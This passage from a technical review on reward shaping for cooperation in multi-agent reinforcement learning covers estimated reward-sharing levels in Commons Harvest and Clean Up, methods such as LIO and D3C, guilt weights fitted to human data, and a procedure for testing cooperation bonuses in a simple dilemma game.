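| 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | reference | 4,173 ± 374 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 0.17 | 4,613 ± 439 | reference |
| 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 0.27 | 4,289 ± 674 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | – | – | 4,313 ± 504 | 0.17 |

The self-interest level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up, about twice the share that agents keep under a team reward. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the Clean Up estimate would also be 0.29 to 0.33, so five runs are too few to say that the two games differ.

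The share s is hard to compare between groups of different sizes. The weight on another player's reward, relative to the agent's own, is easier to compare. At the estimated levels, this relative weight is 0.4 in Commons Harvest and 0.5 in Clean Up. In the running game, it is 0.33.

These estimates depend on the learners as well as the games. Even after sharing, seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less than one agent did alone, so the highest average was not the best possible result. Each step also continued from the previous one, so agents with a lower s had trained for longer.

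The agents' starting point also matters. In a further test, the researchers skipped the gradual steps and trained agents that had only ever played alone. These agents did not learn to cooperate when they kept their whole reward, but they did when trained at s*, where they also did better than agents with a team reward. Agents that kept slightly more than s* also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The measured level is therefore the amount of sharing needed to unlearn selfish behaviour, and agents that have not learned such behaviour may need less.

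### Checking that the game is a dilemma

The researchers also tested whether each game was a social dilemma. They chose one set of trained policies to represent cooperation and another to represent defection, and let mixed groups play 225 episodes for each number of cooperators. They plotted the results as a Schelling diagram, which has one line for what an additional agent earns by cooperating and another for what it earns by defecting, depending on how many others cooperate.

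For the running game, the diagram has only two points on each line:

| Other players who cooperate | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (fear) |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 (greed) |

Willis and colleagues define a game as a social dilemma if the group's total payoff rises with every additional cooperator, defecting gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating in at least one situation, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Commons Harvest and Clean Up met all three conditions. In Commons Harvest, defecting gave a player a higher payoff however many others cooperated. In Clean Up, the total payoff rose sharply when a second agent cooperated, because a single agent cannot clean the river faster than waste builds up.

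Externality Mushrooms did not meet the definition of a social dilemma, although it looks like one. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 split among all five agents, or 0.4 each. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green ones is later surrounded by others doing the same, so even a selfish agent earns more in the long run by eating green. The group's total was highest when one agent defected, and sharing rewards made results slightly worse.

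Agents trained in the full group from the start mostly ate red mushrooms and earned little. Pretraining with a growing number of players solved this without any added reward, which suggests that the game's incentives were not the problem. A researcher who had added a bonus for green mushrooms would probably have seen more cooperation too, and could have mistakenly concluded that the bonus had resolved a conflict of interest.

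A Schelling diagram's accuracy depends on the policies used to produce it. The researchers picked one training run to represent each kind of behaviour, and a different way of defecting could be more profitable than the one they tested.

### Letting agents learn the strength

A designer can let agents adjust the shaping strength instead of fixing it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIO, one of the methods that Altmann and colleagues tested under changing rewards. Each agent has a second neural network that sets how much reward to give each of the others, based on what the agent observes and what the others do. The others learn from their base rewards plus these added rewards. The agent that gave the rewards then observes how the others behave after learning, and adjusts what it gives to raise its own base reward minus a penalty for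 the amounts given.

The designer still has to cap the incentives agents give each other. Yang and colleagues chose caps of 3 in a prisoner's dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Clean Up so that incentives could outweigh any loss from cooperating. The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma run from −3 to 0, so an incentive of 3 is as large as the whole payoff range, which is the override threshold for a cooperation bonus. A penalty for giving incentives discourages such large ones, but it affects only how agents learn to give them and is not subtracted from the reward that trains their behaviour.

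Two LIO agents came close to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. When one LIO agent played with an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. In a two-player Clean Up, one agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their base rewards approached those of a centrally trained pair. The agents were still rewarding cooperators when training ended, so the results do not show what would happen without those rewards.

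Learned payments can also drift. Late in the Clean Up training, the apple collector began rewarding its partner for firing the cleaning beam even when it missed the waste. Yang and colleagues suggest that the collector had "forgotten" the difference because its actual partner no longer missed. They also note that the cost could push payments to zero before they have time to change anyone's behaviour.

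*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) lets agents redistribute existing rewards instead of creating new ones. Each agent decides how to divide its reward between itself and the others, and starts by keeping 99%. It tries a small change in the division for a while. If its results get worse, it moves the division in the opposite direction; otherwise it leaves the division alone. This rule approximates a way to lower the "price of anarchy", the ratio of the group's losses in its worst equilibrium to the lowest losses it could achieve.

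In the one plotted run of a two-player prisoner's dilemma, both agents ended up weighting the two players' losses equally (w = 1/2). The running game needs only w = 1/4, but players in that experiment could choose any degree of cooperation. If c is the level of cooperation a player wants from its partner, a player with weight w chooses wc. The pair's losses are lowest when each player chooses c/2, so 1/2 was the minimum weight for the best outcome.

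Because agents change their weights only when their results get worse, they could settle at a lower weight in a game that needs less sharing. However, the method does not search for the smallest weight that is enough. The formula's penalty for giving away reward would push agents back towards keeping their own, but Gemp and colleagues set its coefficient to zero in every experiment except a coin game, where they used 0.00001. In the running game, agents that had moved past 1/4 would therefore have no incentive to move back.

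The method raised both the group's total and individual rewards in five-player Clean Up. Agents took turns cleaning and all earned something, whereas under a team reward two agents always cleaned while three ate. In the coin game, agents learned to cooperate, went back to defecting for a time and then cooperated again, and the weights they gave each other's rewards rose and fell with their cooperation. Any single figure for the cooperation rate or shaping strength in such a run would depend on when the researchers measured it.

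### Fitting the strength to people

Mehta and Shah tried to measure human guilt instead of tuning the shaping strength. They used data from 40 people who repeatedly chose between a safe payoff and a risky lottery. Sometimes a participant chose only for themselves, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every two to four rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

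The researchers estimated how much a bad result for the partner lowered a participant's happiness, both when the participant had made the choice and when the partner had. They used the difference, 1.118 points, as the guilt weight. They trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery game, in which an agent that chose the risky option lost reward equal to the guilt weight times the amount by which its partner's payoff fell below the lottery's average.

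| Weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 0.484 |

Agents with the fitted weight came closest to the human rate, but this only weakly supports the method. The weight has a standard error of 7.39 (p = 0.44) and a 95% interval from about −13 to 16, so the data are compatible with no guilt at all or with more than ten times the fitted amount. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained each condition with a single random seed, so the gap between 0.398 and 0.459 could be due to chance.

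The weight is also measured in happiness points per bad result, but in the agents' reward it multiplies a shortfall in payoff. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of 0.11, and the agents would have behaved almost selfishly. People may also choose the safe option because they dislike risk, which the agents' base reward does not include, so some of what looks like guilt in the match could be caution. The paper calls the weight "neurally calibrated", but the calculation uses only the happiness ratings and no brain data.

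Estimating the weight from human choices could work better with data in which people trade their own payoff against a partner's, since the weight would then have the right units. It would still describe people only in that task, because no single bonus fits human cooperation across different payoffs. A shaping term that matches people's choices may also be too small to resolve the dilemma, which is acceptable if the aim is to imitate people but not if it is to make agents cooperate.

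### Fading the term out

A designer can also use a strong shaping term early in training and then reduce it to zero. If the agents keep learning for long enough after that, any cooperation that remains must be compatible with the base game. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, cooperation continued after the planning agent stopped intervening in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. In chicken, at least one of the two players went back to defecting.

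Fading out the added reward therefore shows whether it guided agents to an equilibrium that already existed. Fading cannot make cooperation last in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If cooperation seems to survive there, the agents probably haven't explored enough to discover that defecting now earns a higher payoff.

In a repeated game, how agents behave after the bonus is reduced can depend on what they learned while it was strong. The Pavlov strategy can sustain cooperation in the running game at a discount factor of 0.9. But any bonus above 1 also makes it an equilibrium for both players to cooperate unconditionally. Agents that settle into that equilibrium never need to learn how to respond to a defector, and once the bonus drops below 1, each gains by exploiting the other. A bonus that produces very reliable cooperation may therefore prepare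 agents badly for its removal. Baumann and colleagues could not test this because their games were one-shot.

The method that Behboudian and colleagues recommend for single learners also fades out its guidance. The drawback, Forbes and colleagues point out, is that the guidance cannot help in the part of training where it is absent. They also warn that reducing the shaping strength by hand until bad behaviour disappears, but not to zero, does not generally guarantee that the best policy is unchanged.

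Some schedules instead increase the shaping over time. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, used a hand-set "team spirit" that rose during training. Gemp and colleagues report that an agent's weight on its own reward fell from 0.76 to 0.2, at which point all five rewards counted equally. This suits a team that should share one goal, but training that ends on a shared reward does not test whether selfish agents would keep cooperating.

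### A procedure for the running game

Suppose a researcher wants to study a bonus for cooperating in the one-shot running game. The following steps combine calculation, measurement and fading.

1. Calculate both thresholds before training. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a bonus of 1, and cooperation is dominant above 1. For payoffs between 0 and 4, the bonus overrides the game above 4.
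2. Train agents with bonuses on both sides of the equilibrium threshold, such as 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5, and with one bonus above 4 for comparison.
3. Train the same kind of agents with no bonus, and again with no bonus but with each agent receiving the average of the two payoffs. Use the same learning rate and exploration throughout, and start some runs from agents that have already learned to defect.
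4. Repeat the experiment with all payoffs multiplied by 10 and the bonus unchanged, and with R lowered to 2.2.
5. Report the base payoffs separately from the bonus, along with the bonus's share of the trained reward.
6. Reduce the bonus to zero and continue training, with exploration still on.

The next table shows the best action predicted from the calculations. The last column gives the bonus's share of the trained reward when both agents cooperate.

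| Trained reward | Original payoffs | Payoffs × 10 | R = 2.2 | Bonus's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | defect | defect | defect | 0% |
| Bonus of 0.5 | defect | defect | defect | 14% |
| Bonus of 0.9 | defect | defect | defect | 23% |
| Bonus of 1.1 | cooperate | defect | depends on partner | 27% |
| Bonus of 1.5 | cooperate | defect | depends on partner | 33% |
| Bonus of 5 | cooperate | defect | cooperate | 63% |
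| Average of both payoffs | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | – |

Results that differ from these predictions can help identify problems in training. If agents cooperate with a bonus of 0.5, they have probably not finished learning. If they defect with a bonus of 1.1 but cooperate when they receive the average payoff, the likely reason is that the bonus makes cooperating better by only 0.1, while averaging makes it better by 1. If they also defect with the average payoff, the problem is in how they learn or explore.

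Multiplying the payoffs by 10 separates all the bonuses from reward averaging, and lowering R separates the bonus of 5 from the bonuses of 1.1 and 1.5.

The bonus's share of the reward is easy to understand but can mislead. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged but lowers the share for a bonus of 5 from 63% to 28%. Researchers should therefore also report the ratio of the bonus to the override threshold. Here that ratio is 5/4, and it does not change when every payoff rises by the same amount.

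In a game played over many time steps, training has to replace the calculation in the first step, which takes a lot of compute. Willis and colleagues' schedule for seven agents, with seven stages of pretraining and nine of sharing, takes about 1.4 billion training steps over five runs. Their estimates apply only to shared rewards, so a researcher using a different shaping term would have to repeat the sweep with that term.

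The thresholds and the predictions in the table follow from the payoffs by arithmetic. Experiments by Willis and colleagues support starting from selfish agents and including a team reward, those by Altmann and colleagues support rescaling the payoffs, and those by Baumann and colleagues support removing the shaping term. The advice to choose bonuses around the threshold, report the bonus's size in two ways, keep exploring while it fades and combine all six steps into one procedure is inferred from the calculations and from how learners fail. The right number of runs is uncertain, though the borderline result in Clean Up suggests using more than five.
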